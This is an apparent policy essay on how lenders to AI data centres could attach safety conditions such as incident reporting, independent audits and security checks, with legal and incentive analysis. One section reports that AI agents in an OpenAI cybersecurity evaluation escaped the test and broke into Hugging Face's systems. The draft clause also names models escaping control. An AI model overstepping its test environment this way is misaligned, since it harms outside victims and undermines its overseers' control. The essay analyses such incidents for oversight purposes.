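The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes* describes a stricter term proposed for GMI Cloud, a neocloud that wants to borrow $300 million for chips to serve the Chinese company Tencent. GMI Cloud would have to repay the whole loan early if the US government put Tencent on a list of restricted parties. Nobody could dispute such a breach, because the government decides who is on the list. But GMI Cloud can't control that decision, and it would owe the full amount just as it lost its customer. Although the lenders have reason to want this term, because Tencent's payments support the loan, a safety condition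 is meant to change someone's conduct and so should bind a party that can comply.

Lenders may also refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows them a US licence, according to a lawyer cited in The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A licence makes a good condition precedent because the bank only has to check a document from a government agency. Lenders couldn't copy this directly for AI safety, because a developer's registration under New York's new AI law, for example, doesn't prove that its AI is safe.

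### Five possible conditions

A safety condition should bind a party that can control the result. Someone outside the company should be able to check compliance, and both sides should be able to recognise a breach. The remedy should be in proportion to the breach, or lenders will be reluctant to use it. The table applies these tests to five conditions that lenders might consider.

| Condition | Who can control it? | Can an outsider verify it? | Is a breach clear? | Proportionate remedy |
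|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey named AI laws | The developer | Mostly by waiting for a regulator | Yes, after a ruling | A plan to comply |
| Publish a safety framework and keep to it | The developer | Publication is easy to check, compliance is hard | Only if the framework is specific | An explanation, then an audit |
| Commission an independent audit | The developer | Yes | Yes if the audit is missing, less so if its findings are poor | Withheld payouts until the audit arrives |
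| Report serious incidents promptly | The developer, once it knows | Hard, because a hidden incident leaves no report | Yes, if the contract lists the incidents | Mild for lateness, severe for concealment |
| Meet security standards and check customers at the site | Mostly the site's operator | Yes, by inspection | Usually | Repairs, or cutting off a customer |

#### Obeying named laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A developer whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also register with the state, publish a safety framework and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

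Other states have similar laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, Tam's overview of the rules. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315.

Loans already contain general promises to obey the law. In NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*, the Singapore bank DBS describes warranties of compliance with domestic and international law as standard. Naming the RAISE Act in a loan to a landlord, which trains no models, would add little to these promises unless the lease also made the developer promise to comply with the Act.

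Lenders would also struggle to tell whether a developer had broken the Act. The condition could apply only after a ruling in a case brought by New York's Attorney General, who announced an AI enforcement unit in November. That would be clear, but a case might take years. By then the state might already have penalised the developer, so lenders could reasonably require only a plan to prevent another violation.

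The laws named in the loan might not last as long as the loan. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that one of the bill's sponsors published an explanation in November under which more protective state laws could stand. If Congress overrode the RAISE Act in 2028, a promise to obey it would no longer require anything. Lenders could avoid this by copying the duties they want into the contract. The bill limits what states may require, so a developer's private promise would probably survive.

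Lenders could base a safety condition on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, rather than copy one state's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

#### Keeping to a published framework

A safety framework is a developer's statement of how it will assess and reduce serious risks. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's framework must cover subjects such as catastrophic risk, decisions to release a model, outside evaluation, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

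The developer writes the framework, as a borrower writes its own management plan under the Equator Principles, so it can hardly complain that the terms are impossible to meet. But a promise to "take appropriate precautions" is almost impossible to break, whereas anyone with access to the test results can easily check whether the developer kept a promise to withhold a model that fails a named test.

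If a developer could lose its financing for breaking the framework, its lawyers would have good reason to remove the specific promises. Lenders could ask for advance notice of any change and the reason for it. They could also keep the penalty mild, so that a precise framework didn't leave the developer worse off than a vague one.

#### Independent audits

An auditor with access to the developer's records can check what outsiders can't see. *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, from the research group AI Now Institute, recommends a similar approach for federal support to data centers. It calls for using independent data to verify compliance, rather than accepting a company's own statement as proof.

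Lenders should treat a missing audit differently from one with unfavorable findings. It is easy to check whether a report arrived by 31 March, but auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a developer tested a model well enough. If every criticism were a breach, the developer would look for the most lenient auditor. Lenders could instead make a missing audit a breach and require the developer to respond in writing to any serious criticism.

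The developer would probably pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. Lenders could reduce this problem by approving the auditor and receiving the report directly. A loan signed now could require the first audit before 2028, when the Illinois requirement begins. The auditor would then have no established practice to follow, so the first reports might be hard to compare.

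#### Reporting incidents

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases. A Utah bill that failed this year would have allowed 15 days. A developer that already has to write a report for New York could send its lenders a copy with almost no extra work.

Lenders would have difficulty finding out about incidents that the developer doesn't report. They may hear about one only from a victim, a journalist or an employee, so they should avoid giving the developer a strong reason to stay silent.

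Suppose reporting an incident would lead lenders to delay funding, which would cost the developer $100 million. Hiding it would cost $500 million if the lenders found out, but the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, so the expected cost is $50 million. A developer that considered only money would hide the incident. If reporting led only to a $5 million audit, the same developer would report it. The condition should therefore penalise concealment heavily and should not treat the incident itself as a breach.

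#### Security and customer checks

Security standards suit a building better than the other conditions do. An inspector can check who may enter the computer halls, whether staff record visits and how the operator separates one customer's network from another's. The operator controls most of this, so a lender that has a contract with the operator can ask it directly to fix problems.

Banks are already asking who uses their clients' chips. The lawyer cited in The Jakarta Post expects data center operators to ask customers to say who uses their computing capacity and to report changes in ownership or use. A safety condition could use the same questions to keep chips away from a customer that intends to build weapons.

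These checks can fail. Campbell's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* reports that in 2025 the two banks financed an operator that had dealings with Megaspeed. The United States is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If two of the world's largest banks can miss such a risk, a promise to check customers needs a test of whether the checks work.

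They can also delay harmless projects. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* reports that a loan for Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, has stalled even though its only customers are American. The lead banks need clearance from the US export agency before they can resume work. Andrew Caridas, a lawyer quoted by NDTV Profit, warns that limits on the use of computing power can make a project less valuable and less resilient, because the operator has fewer customers to turn to if one leaves.

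Customer checks also do little to reduce the risk from the largest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known and would pass almost any identity check, and the serious risk lies in what their models might do. Lenders who care about that risk would need to set conditions on the developer. Reporting and audit requirements look the most practical because a breach is relatively easy to define.

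### A draft condition on reporting and audits

In plain words, a condition that combined reporting with audits could read:

1. The AI developer will tell the lenders' agent about a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one of its models was involved.
2. An incident is serious if a model, in testing or in use, enters a computer system without permission, contributes to a death or serious injury, or escapes the developer's control. The theft of a model's weights is also a serious incident.
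3. Within 30 days of the first report, the developer will explain what happened and what it has changed.
4. Every year, an independent auditor will check whether the developer has kept to its published safety framework. Lenders with one-third of the debt may also order an audit after a serious incident. The developer pays for the audits, and the lenders approve the auditor and receive its report.
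5. These duties cover every model that the developer or its affiliates train or run, at any site.
6. An incident is not a breach. If a report or audit is more than ten days late, the lenders may withhold further payouts until it arrives. They may declare a default only if the developer knowingly conceals an incident or refuses an audit for six months.

The one-third rule prevents a majority that cares only about repayment from blocking an audit. The reference to affiliates prevents a developer from moving a risky model to a sister company. AI Now similarly recommends that limits and disclosure duties attached to public support apply to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together.

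#### From the loan to the developer

Suppose the SPV in the earlier example leases its data center to a cloud company, which sells the computing power to an AI developer. (Oracle and OpenAI have a similar relationship at Vantage's campuses.) The condition then has to pass through three contracts.

| Contract | Who makes the promise | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | The SPV, to the banks | To put the condition in the lease and not weaken it without the banks' consent |
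| Lease | The cloud company, to the SPV | To put the condition in its contract with the developer |
| Cloud contract | The AI developer, to the cloud company | To report, accept audits and pay any costs that its own breach causes |

The SPV and the cloud company promise only what they can control, which is the wording of their own contracts. The banks can ask to see all three contracts before the first payout. If the developer signed its cloud contract a year earlier, the cloud company would have to persuade the developer to accept new duties, perhaps by offering a lower price.

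The draft has the developer report directly to the agent, the bank that acts for the group of lenders, instead of through the same chain of companies. If the developer took 72 hours to tell the cloud company, and the cloud company and the SPV each took three business days to pass the report on, the banks would hear more than a week after the developer knew. Each company in the middle could also soften a report that might disrupt its business.

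The lenders would be in a stronger position with a direct agreement, a short contract between them and the developer. In project finance, lenders often sign such agreements with a borrower's most important customers or contractors. Here, the agreement would let the lenders demand a late report directly from the developer instead of asking the SPV to press the cloud company.

A real financing might have to pass on the safety conditions differently. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan, Goldman Curb Exposure on $5 Billion Volta AI Loan Sale* reports that Volta will rent its Norwegian data center from Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner, and sell computing power to Anthropic under a six-year agreement. Volta could put the loan's reporting duties directly into its contract with Anthropic. Rules on physical security might have to go into Volta's lease with Bitdeer, which operates data centers and would help manage the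 site. The $3.7 billion chip loan and the $1.3 billion term loan could use the same wording, so that Anthropic would have only one set of duties.

#### Who pays for a breach

If the developer misses an audit, the banks would withhold money from the SPV, which did nothing wrong. For example, if they hold back a $50 million payout for two months and the SPV borrows that amount elsewhere at 12% a year, it would pay $1 million in interest. The lease should let the SPV recover that interest from the cloud company, and the cloud contract should let the cloud company recover it from the developer.

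A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would barely notice a $1 million bill, but a delay in getting computing power it had counted on could cost it much more. The condition therefore has the most influence while the developer is still waiting for the building to open.

#### What lenders should be told

An incident report can describe a security flaw that hasn't been fixed, and sending that description to every lender would make another attack easier. More than 50 lenders joined the loans for Vantage's campuses. To limit this risk, the first notice could give only the kind of incident, the date and whether the developer had contained it. A technical expert working for the lenders could read the full report.

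A fund that received an incident report might also have to stop trading the company's debt for a while, because securities laws generally restrict trading on important information that the public doesn't have. Some funds would therefore rather not see the report. The agent could send the details only to lenders that had agreed to the trading restriction.

### The draft applied to the Hugging Face breach

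In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack a few days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

Suppose the loans for Vantage's campuses had contained the draft condition and Oracle had passed it on to OpenAI. OpenAI would have had to report because it ran the agents, even if none of them ran in Vantage's buildings. Vantage and Oracle would have had no duty to report, and neither could normally have seen what OpenAI's agents were doing.

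The words "in testing or in use" would matter here because the agents were taking part in an evaluation. A condition that covered only released products might not have applied to one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

The 72 hours would have begun when OpenAI had good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. If they had begun with the attack, OpenAI could have broken the condition before it knew there was anything to report. However, the draft rule rewards a developer for not investigating. Lenders could also require the developer to keep records of what its agents do and to investigate promptly when another company reports an attack. An auditor could then check whether the developer should have known sooner.

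The lenders would have learned from the first notice that OpenAI's agents had entered another company's systems and whether the agents still had access. The 30-day account would have explained how the agents got out of the evaluation and what OpenAI had changed. Hugging Face would have received nothing under the condition, because it had no part in the financing. A duty to warn victims would have to come from the law or another promise by the developer.

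Lenders holding one-third of the debt could then have ordered an audit. If OpenAI had refused, the lenders could have withheld any money not yet paid to Vantage. They couldn't have declared a default over the attack itself, but they could have used what they learned when deciding whether to finance OpenAI's next data center.

The condition would not have stopped the attack once it began. An earlier audit might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its evaluations, but only if OpenAI's framework had covered isolation. Under the draft, the auditor checks whether a developer keeps its own promises, so a developer that promised nothing about isolation could pass. Lenders could fix this by listing a few subjects that every audit must cover, including the security of test environments, though each added subject would make the condition harder to negotiate.

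### Why one building is a poor boundary

A developer can train one model at several sites and run copies of it at others, but a landlord's lenders might limit a safety condition to the building they finance.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and divides the work equally among three campuses. The model is above the RAISE Act's threshold of 10²⁶, but each campus performs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each campus's lenders copied the threshold but counted only the work done there, none of the three loans' safety conditions would apply. The Act also counts later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the threshold, and the developer might do that at a fourth site.

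Security is tied more closely to a building, but one lender can still reduce the risk of theft only partly. Suppose copies of a model's weights are stored at five sites, and each site has an independent 2% chance of a theft each year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 9.6%. If one lender made the site it financed perfectly secure, the chance would fall only to about 7.8%, because a thief could still steal a copy from any of the other four.

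The lenders could require physical security and customer checks only at the site, where the operator can control them, and require reporting and audits for the developer's work everywhere. But if the developer used ten sites and each group of lenders demanded its own $3 million audit, it would pay $30 million a year for ten similar audits. One audit that all the lenders accepted would cost $3 million and probably be more thorough. The lenders would need some agreement on what it should cover, but each could still decide how to respond to the findings.

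### Whether enforcement would hurt the lender

Lenders have good reason not to seize a data center over a safety breach. In the earlier example, they would lose $200 million in a forced sale, as well as the tenant whose rent was repaying them. KSL's *Private credit roundup* explains that long-term customer contracts make lenders less dependent on the resale value of chips. Without the tenant, they would depend more on that resale value, which falls quickly.

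The public might not be any safer either. A new owner would want to use the chips, and the highest bidder could be a less careful developer. The first developer might also move its work to another site. A seizure could then cost the lenders $200 million without preventing any harm, and a developer that expected this would not take the threat seriously.

This is a strong objection to making seizure the main remedy. Withheld payouts and mandatory audits are more believable threats because lenders can use them without selling anything. Banks are already considering withholding money over export controls. The Jakarta Post reports that lenders may cancel a signed but undrawn loan if the neocloud fails to get a licence. Pausing one payout is milder, and the lenders can release the money as soon as the developer complies.

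The banks have less leverage after construction, when they have no more payouts to withhold. They could still order an audit, or stop the SPV from paying dividends to its owner until the developer cooperates. If the SPV made $15 million of profit a year, a six-month block would keep $7.5 million in its account. The owner would press its tenant to fix the problem, and would get the money once the developer complied. But the block would hurt the owner more than the developer, so the lease and cloud contract would again have to pass the cost on to the developer.

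AI Now proposes that government support for data centers carry automatic penalties proportionate to each violation, and that companies that repeatedly break the rules lose support. Lenders could scale penalties in a similar way by automatically blocking dividends when a borrower misses an audit and lifting the block when the audit arrives. An automatic penalty would also make it harder for lenders to overlook a breach in return for a fee, especially if changing the rule required more than a simple majority.

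Even so, a rich developer could accept mild penalties rather than change its behavior. An audit could still affect it, because its lenders could use the findings when it next needed money. The findings might matter more than the original penalty to a developer that expects to finance new chips every few years, but they would matter much less if the next lenders never asked to see the audit.

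## Whether lenders have the motive and the legal freedom to ask

The next lenders would ask to see a safety audit only if they expected to gain from it. Lenders gain mainly by avoiding losses on their loans, but an AI incident can greatly harm the public without causing such a loss.

A safety test can be worth far more to the public than to the banks. Suppose the SPV from the earlier examples, which still owes its banks $600 million, has an AI developer as its tenant, and a safety test would cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 1% to 0.5%. If an incident would do $20 billion of harm to other people, the test is worth $100 million a year to the public. The banks lose money only if the incident also makes the developer stop paying rent. If the chance of that is one in ten, and the banks would then lose $200 million on the sale of the building, the test is worth $100,000 a year to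 them. A bank that cared only about its own money would not risk losing the deal by requiring the test.

### How an AI incident could reach a lender

Harm caused by an AI model could most obviously reach lenders through a lawsuit. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance may not be adequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A large enough judgment could leave a developer unable to pay its rent. But in a bankruptcy, secured lenders can usually sell their collateral before victims receive anything from it. In Anthropic's chip financing, the SPV owns the racks, so people who sued Anthropic would normally have no claim on them.

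Regulators could fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model that earns much of its revenue, and customers might leave even without an order. Lenders to neoclouds are more exposed to these losses than lenders to a landlord with a long lease. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* explains that CoreWeave rents buildings for 15 years or more and resells the capacity to companies such as OpenAI for shorter periods. If an incident led those customers not to renew, CoreWeave would still owe its landlords, and it already has $72 billion in liabilities.

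An incident could also halt work at a site. In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Stack is building for OpenAI's use, because of a delay in getting power. Mint's *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* reports that the notice led lenders to ask who pays when a project runs late for reasons outside the parties' control. Lawyers told Reuters that force majeure clauses were becoming more common in data center development agreements. If a government stopped AI training after an accident, a tenant might argue that the order excused it from paying, and its landlord's lenders would then have a direct interest in preventing accidents.

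Delays can hurt more than one lender. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a mix of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments in which one failure can expose several backers and insurers to losses.

A lender with loans across the industry has more reason to worry than a bank with one loan. Suppose a fund has lent $30 billion to many AI companies, and a serious incident at any one developer would frighten customers and regulators enough to cost the fund 10% of that. The test in the first example would then be worth $15 million a year to the fund (0.5% × $3 billion), 150 times what it was worth to the banks. If the test cost $5 million a year, the fund would have good reason to demand it. Apollo or JPMorgan might be in this position, although nobody has published an estimate of what an AI accident would cost either of them.

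### What protects lenders from the loss

Many financings leave lenders with little exposure to a developer's mistakes. Under SpaceX's "hell or high water" lease, an accident would cost the noteholders money only if it left SpaceX unable or unwilling to pay. Broadcom's backstop protects Anthropic's senior chip lenders even if Anthropic stops paying. In the first example, the safety test would be worth only $25,000 a year to the banks if a supplier covered $150 million of their $200 million loss.

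Collateral protects lenders because a data center can serve another tenant. Chips also keep their value after an accident if other developers still want them. The protection is weaker after an industry-wide shock, when many lenders might try to sell chips at once.

Short loans also reduce lenders' exposure. Anthropic's rent repays its chip financing over five years, so lenders repaid by 2032 lose nothing if a model trained in 2033 causes a disaster. If the chance of an incident is a constant 1% each year, a five-year lender faces about a 5% chance of one before its loan ends, and a 15-year lender about 14%. Investors in tradable notes may hold them for only a few months.

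Most banks also have a small share of their money in AI. *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Chicago Fed staff article, estimates that loans to AI-related industries average about 0.8% of large banks' total assets. Commitments to lend are much larger, averaging about 25% of tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs a bank's losses, though this figure includes software, energy and chip companies that may have little to do with AI developers. The article discusses falling investment, reliance on a few connected companies and equipment that becomes obsolete, but not harm from AI models.

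### How debt could discourage a safety pause

Fixed rent protects the lender by leaving more of the risk with the developer, which may make the developer more reluctant to pause when it finds a problem. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month, pays $600 million a month for computing power and takes its models offline for two months to fix a dangerous flaw. If it pays only for the computing it uses, it loses $2 billion in revenue and saves $1.2 billion, so the pause costs it $800 million. If it owes a fixed rent, it saves nothing and the pause costs $2 billion. If it had only $1 billion in cash, it would miss the second month's rent.

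The effect depends on what the developer pauses. If it stops training but keeps selling access to its existing models, it still earns revenue and may even use the idle chips to serve customers. It would lose revenue later if the next model is late and customers move to a rival. Debt should therefore discourage withdrawing a popular model much more than pausing training for two weeks.

Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth than it expects could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. The warning applies to slow growth from any cause, which could include a long safety pause.

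Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business a fixed amount of about $3.1 billion a month once it receives all the computing power it ordered, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, though it was rising fast. Anthropic has also promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036.

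Lenders could reduce the pressure by letting a developer postpone rent during a safety pause. In the example, postponing $1.2 billion for a year at 8% interest would cost the developer $96 million, far less than a default would. An auditor would have to confirm the reason for the pause, because a developer short of customers would be tempted to claim it had paused for safety. The SPV's lenders would also have to wait for their money, so they would have to agree before the SPV signed the lease.

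#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which offers a limited test of whether debt makes it harder for AI companies to pause. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September.

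OpenAI did this despite very large spending plans. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February that its computing bill would be about $600 billion. By July the figure was $856 billion, and OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion in cash. Those plans evidently did not prevent a two-week pause. They might have shortened it, but there is no public evidence of that.

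In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its finances were strong enough to allow this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. That sum would cover the full SpaceX payments for about three and a half years, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

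Nothing public shows that a lender pressed either company to resume, or that either company based the length of its pause on its debts. The pauses are also a weak test because they were partial, both companies could still sell their existing models, and Anthropic's payments to SpaceX had not yet reached their full level. A developer with little cash that had to withdraw its main product would be a much better test.

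Competition could also explain any reluctance to pause. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. A company with no debt could take the same position because it feared falling behind. Showing that debt mattered would require evidence such as a board paper that discussed loan payments, or a comparison of similar developers with different amounts of debt.

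### Local opposition as a credit risk

Senior bankers already consider local opposition when they assess loans for data center projects, Reuters reported in August 2026. Residents complain about noise, power bills and water use, and lenders worry that the complaints will delay or cancel a project. One bank source said community concerns were part of the bank's credit risk assessment (*US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition*, Idaho Business Review, 2026).

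The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that faced local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, and 45, worth $68 billion, in the second. Banks typically begin discussing a loan at least a year before construction, so a cancelled project can waste a lot of their work even if they never lend.

Some banks have turned this worry into loan terms. CyrusOne, a data center company facing opposition to a $500 million site in Illinois, has a $9.7 billion credit facility. The company can use part of that money for new construction only if all permits and leases are in place. Karen Fang of Bank of America told Reuters that she looks at a project's "readiness", which includes support from the people who will live near it.

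Lenders therefore care about harm to other people when those people can delay repayment. Local residents can object to a data center at a planning meeting before the bank has lent anything. The potential victims of an AI model may live in another country and not know which data center the developer will use, so they have no similar way to threaten the loan. If a law made a building permit depend on a tenant's safety audit, lenders would have to consider AI safety along with local opposition when they assess the loan.

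The banks' response also shows the limits of this motive. They are leaning toward states that welcome data centers, which protects their loans but does not reduce noise or water use there. A banker at a foreign lender said investors were becoming comfortable pricing the risk of cancellation. Related Digital's $16 billion Michigan campus for Oracle is going ahead despite local opposition. Similarly, lenders worried about AI regulation might favor developers in lenient places or charge more, without making any model safer.

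### What happened when lenders could owe for pollution

American law once gave lenders a much stronger reason to examine borrowers. The Superfund law of 1980 made the owners and operators of contaminated land liable for its cleanup, often regardless of fault. It exempted lenders that held an interest in the property mainly to protect a loan and did not participate in managing the site. Congress left the meaning of "participate" unclear.

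In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court read the exemption narrowly. Fleet had lent to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt. After the company's plant closed, Fleet hired a contractor to auction some of the equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency later found about 700 drums of toxic chemicals and a large amount of asbestos at the plant, spent nearly $400,000 on the site and sued for the cost. The court said a lender could be liable if it was involved deeply enough in a borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower treated its waste, even if it had never used that influence.

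The court hoped that lenders would investigate how borrowers handled waste and require improvements before lending. The ruling encouraged environmental checks, because a $1 million loan could leave a bank with a much larger cleanup bill. Bankers also complained that the ruling made them wary of lending to businesses likely to have polluted land, even businesses that were careful.

The ruling also discouraged some useful oversight. A bank could reduce its risk by inspecting the land before lending, but a covenant that gave it power over the borrower's waste might count as the ability to influence. The bank might therefore be safer if it inspected the land once and did not oversee the borrower's waste afterward.

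Congress addressed this in 1996. Under the amended law, a lender participates in management only if it actually takes part, for instance by taking over decisions about environmental compliance, and not merely because it could influence the borrower. Putting environmental terms in a loan, monitoring them and enforcing them does not by itself make a lender liable. Banks still had reason to check land for contamination after 1996, because contaminated collateral is hard to sell.

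AI lenders lack both of these reasons. No comparable federal law makes the owner or financier of a data center pay for harm done by a tenant's model. A dangerous model also doesn't contaminate the building, so if its developer left after a disaster, the next tenant could wipe the chips and use them as before.

### What could give AI lenders a similar motive

A legislature could create liability that combined the two stages of the pollution law. For example, a lender might owe part of victims' losses if it financed a large developer without asking for an independent safety audit, and owe nothing if it obtained the audit and followed up on serious findings. Lenders would then have a reason to ask, and would know how much checking was enough. But they might treat the audit as paperwork and stop looking for problems it didn't cover. If the law applied only to banks, developers could avoid it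 by borrowing from private credit funds.

Insurance might create a motive without a new law. Lenders already review insurance before they finance a data center, and they could require the developer to insure itself against claims from people its models harm. The insurer would then lose money when a model hurt someone, even if the developer kept paying its rent. The insurer could ask for tests or charge careless developers more. The credit insurance that banks now buy would not have this effect, because it pays only when a borrower defaults.

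A policy limit caps an insurer's loss, so an insurer that covered the first $1 billion of a $20 billion disaster would lose the same amount if the damage doubled. Anthropic's doubts about adequate cover also suggest that lenders could ask for more insurance than anyone would sell.

Bank supervisors could ask banks to estimate how an AI accident would affect their loans, but American regulators would have to limit the question to financial risk. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalized a rule against criticizing banks over "reputation risk". According to Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk*, the rule covers bad publicity with no clear and direct link to a bank's financial or operational condition. An examiner could still ask whether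 a lawsuit against a developer would leave a bank unpaid, but could not object to a loan only because the public disliked the developer.

Supervisors are not currently moving toward asking banks about accidents. The OCC's November warning about AI infrastructure concerned funding and depreciation. Even if the OCC did ask about accidents, banks would have reason to study only the part of the harm that they might bear themselves.

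Private credit funds answer to their own investors, such as pension funds and insurers. A pension fund that supplies $500 million of a $10 billion credit fund, for example, could ask the manager to obtain safety audits from AI borrowers, and decline to invest in the manager's next fund if the manager refused. The pension fund may have more reason to ask than the manager does, because it also owns shares in companies across the economy, which could lose value after a major AI accident.

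Current calls for action on pension funds are about preventing financial losses. AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* recommends that federal policymakers keep pension funds away from speculative securities linked to data centers, perhaps by requiring them to sell. A pension fund that sold its notes would reduce its financial risk but lose its chance to influence the borrower.

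### Liability for lenders who take control

A lender that goes beyond protecting its loan and starts to run the borrower can become liable for the borrower's debts. The best-known American example is *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981). Cargill, a grain company, financed a small grain business called Warren. Cargill could veto dividends and new mortgages, audited Warren's books, and regularly told Warren's managers what to do. When Warren collapsed, it owed farmers about $2 million for their grain. Minnesota's highest court held that Warren had acted as Cargill's agent, so Cargill owed the farmers the money.

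The court recognized that lenders often have some of these powers, but it based its decision on the combination of them and on Cargill's aim of securing a supply of grain instead of just earning interest. Suppliers that finance or guarantee AI projects should be more careful than an ordinary bank, since they too have a commercial purpose beyond the loan. A backstop alone would not give Broadcom that kind of control over Anthropic.

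A bankruptcy court can also move a lender's claim behind those of other creditors if the lender used its control unfairly. A secured lender could lose more from that than from the original safety problem.

These rules apply to banks and private credit funds alike. They allow many safety conditions, because courts generally accept covenants, reports and the right to stop lending as normal parts of a loan. A reporting and audit clause should carry little legal risk, but the risk would be much greater if lenders could approve each new model, choose its safety tests and direct the staff who ran them. If a model later hurt someone, victims could argue that the lenders had shared in the decision to release it.

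### Competition law and joint refusals

US competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and it covers private credit funds as well as banks. A lender acting alone can normally refuse to finance developers that lack a safety audit. But if ten competing lenders agree to refuse those developers, they risk a claim that they have organized a boycott. A developer could argue that the agreement raised its borrowing costs or kept it from competing.

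A safety motive might not protect lenders from antitrust liability if they agreed on common conditions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense. Lenders might do better by showing that a common audit made loans cheaper to assess, but they could not rely on the claim that competition between lenders was itself unsafe.

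Lenders on a single loan have more freedom because they have to agree on terms to lend together. In 2005, a federal appeals court also let companies that had financed United Airlines' planes negotiate as a group with the bankrupt airline. The court reasoned that competition matters when lenders make loans, and that working together to collect on existing loans is different. Fifty lenders to one data center could therefore probably enforce the loan's audit clause together. They would take a greater risk if they also agreed never to make any loan without that clause.

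A published model clause that each lender is free to use, change or ignore is legally safer than a joint promise. The Equator Principles take this approach by leaving lending decisions to each member. Lenders give up some leverage over developers this way. A law requiring every lender to use the same clause would keep that leverage without an agreement among lenders.

### Fair access to banking

The newest limit comes from a campaign against "debanking", the refusal of banking services to people or businesses because of their views or lawful activities. The OCC tried to regulate this in January 2021 with a rule for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. S&P Global's *Bank regulator finalizes controversial 'fair access' rule as agency head departs* reports that these banks could still turn down a customer if a quantitative, impartial and risk-based assessment supported it. The OCC paused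 the rule later that month, and it never took effect.

President Trump revived the policy in August 2025 with *Executive Order 14331*, which requires banking decisions to rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Its definition of debanking covers both refusals and worse loan terms if the lender imposes them because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because the lender disfavors a lawful business "for political reasons". A safety condition could fall within the definition if a regulator thought the bank's motive was political.

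The order mainly directs regulators to review the banks they supervise and to penalize debanking that violates existing law. It creates no right for a developer to sue a lender. Its definition of debanking mentions any "other financial services provider", which could include a private credit fund. But the agencies that carry out the order are the Small Business Administration and the regulators of banks, savings associations and credit unions, so most private funds are outside their authority.

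#### The firearms example

The closest case to an AI safety condition concerns guns. In preliminary findings from December 2025, the OCC (2025) criticized a bank that would serve certain firearms makers and sellers only if they followed what the bank considered "best practices" for sales. The businesses were legal, and the bank wanted them to do more than the law required. The bank said it was concerned that gun violence would damage its reputation. Another bank refused to help a firearms company sell shares because the company's sales policies fell short of the bank's standards, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026).

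A bank that required AI developers to follow its own best practices for testing could face the same criticism. The bank would have a better answer if it could show that an incident would threaten repayment. In the SPV example, the bank might estimate that losing one large customer would leave the developer unable to pay its $120 million rent, and ask for an audit of the models that customer used.

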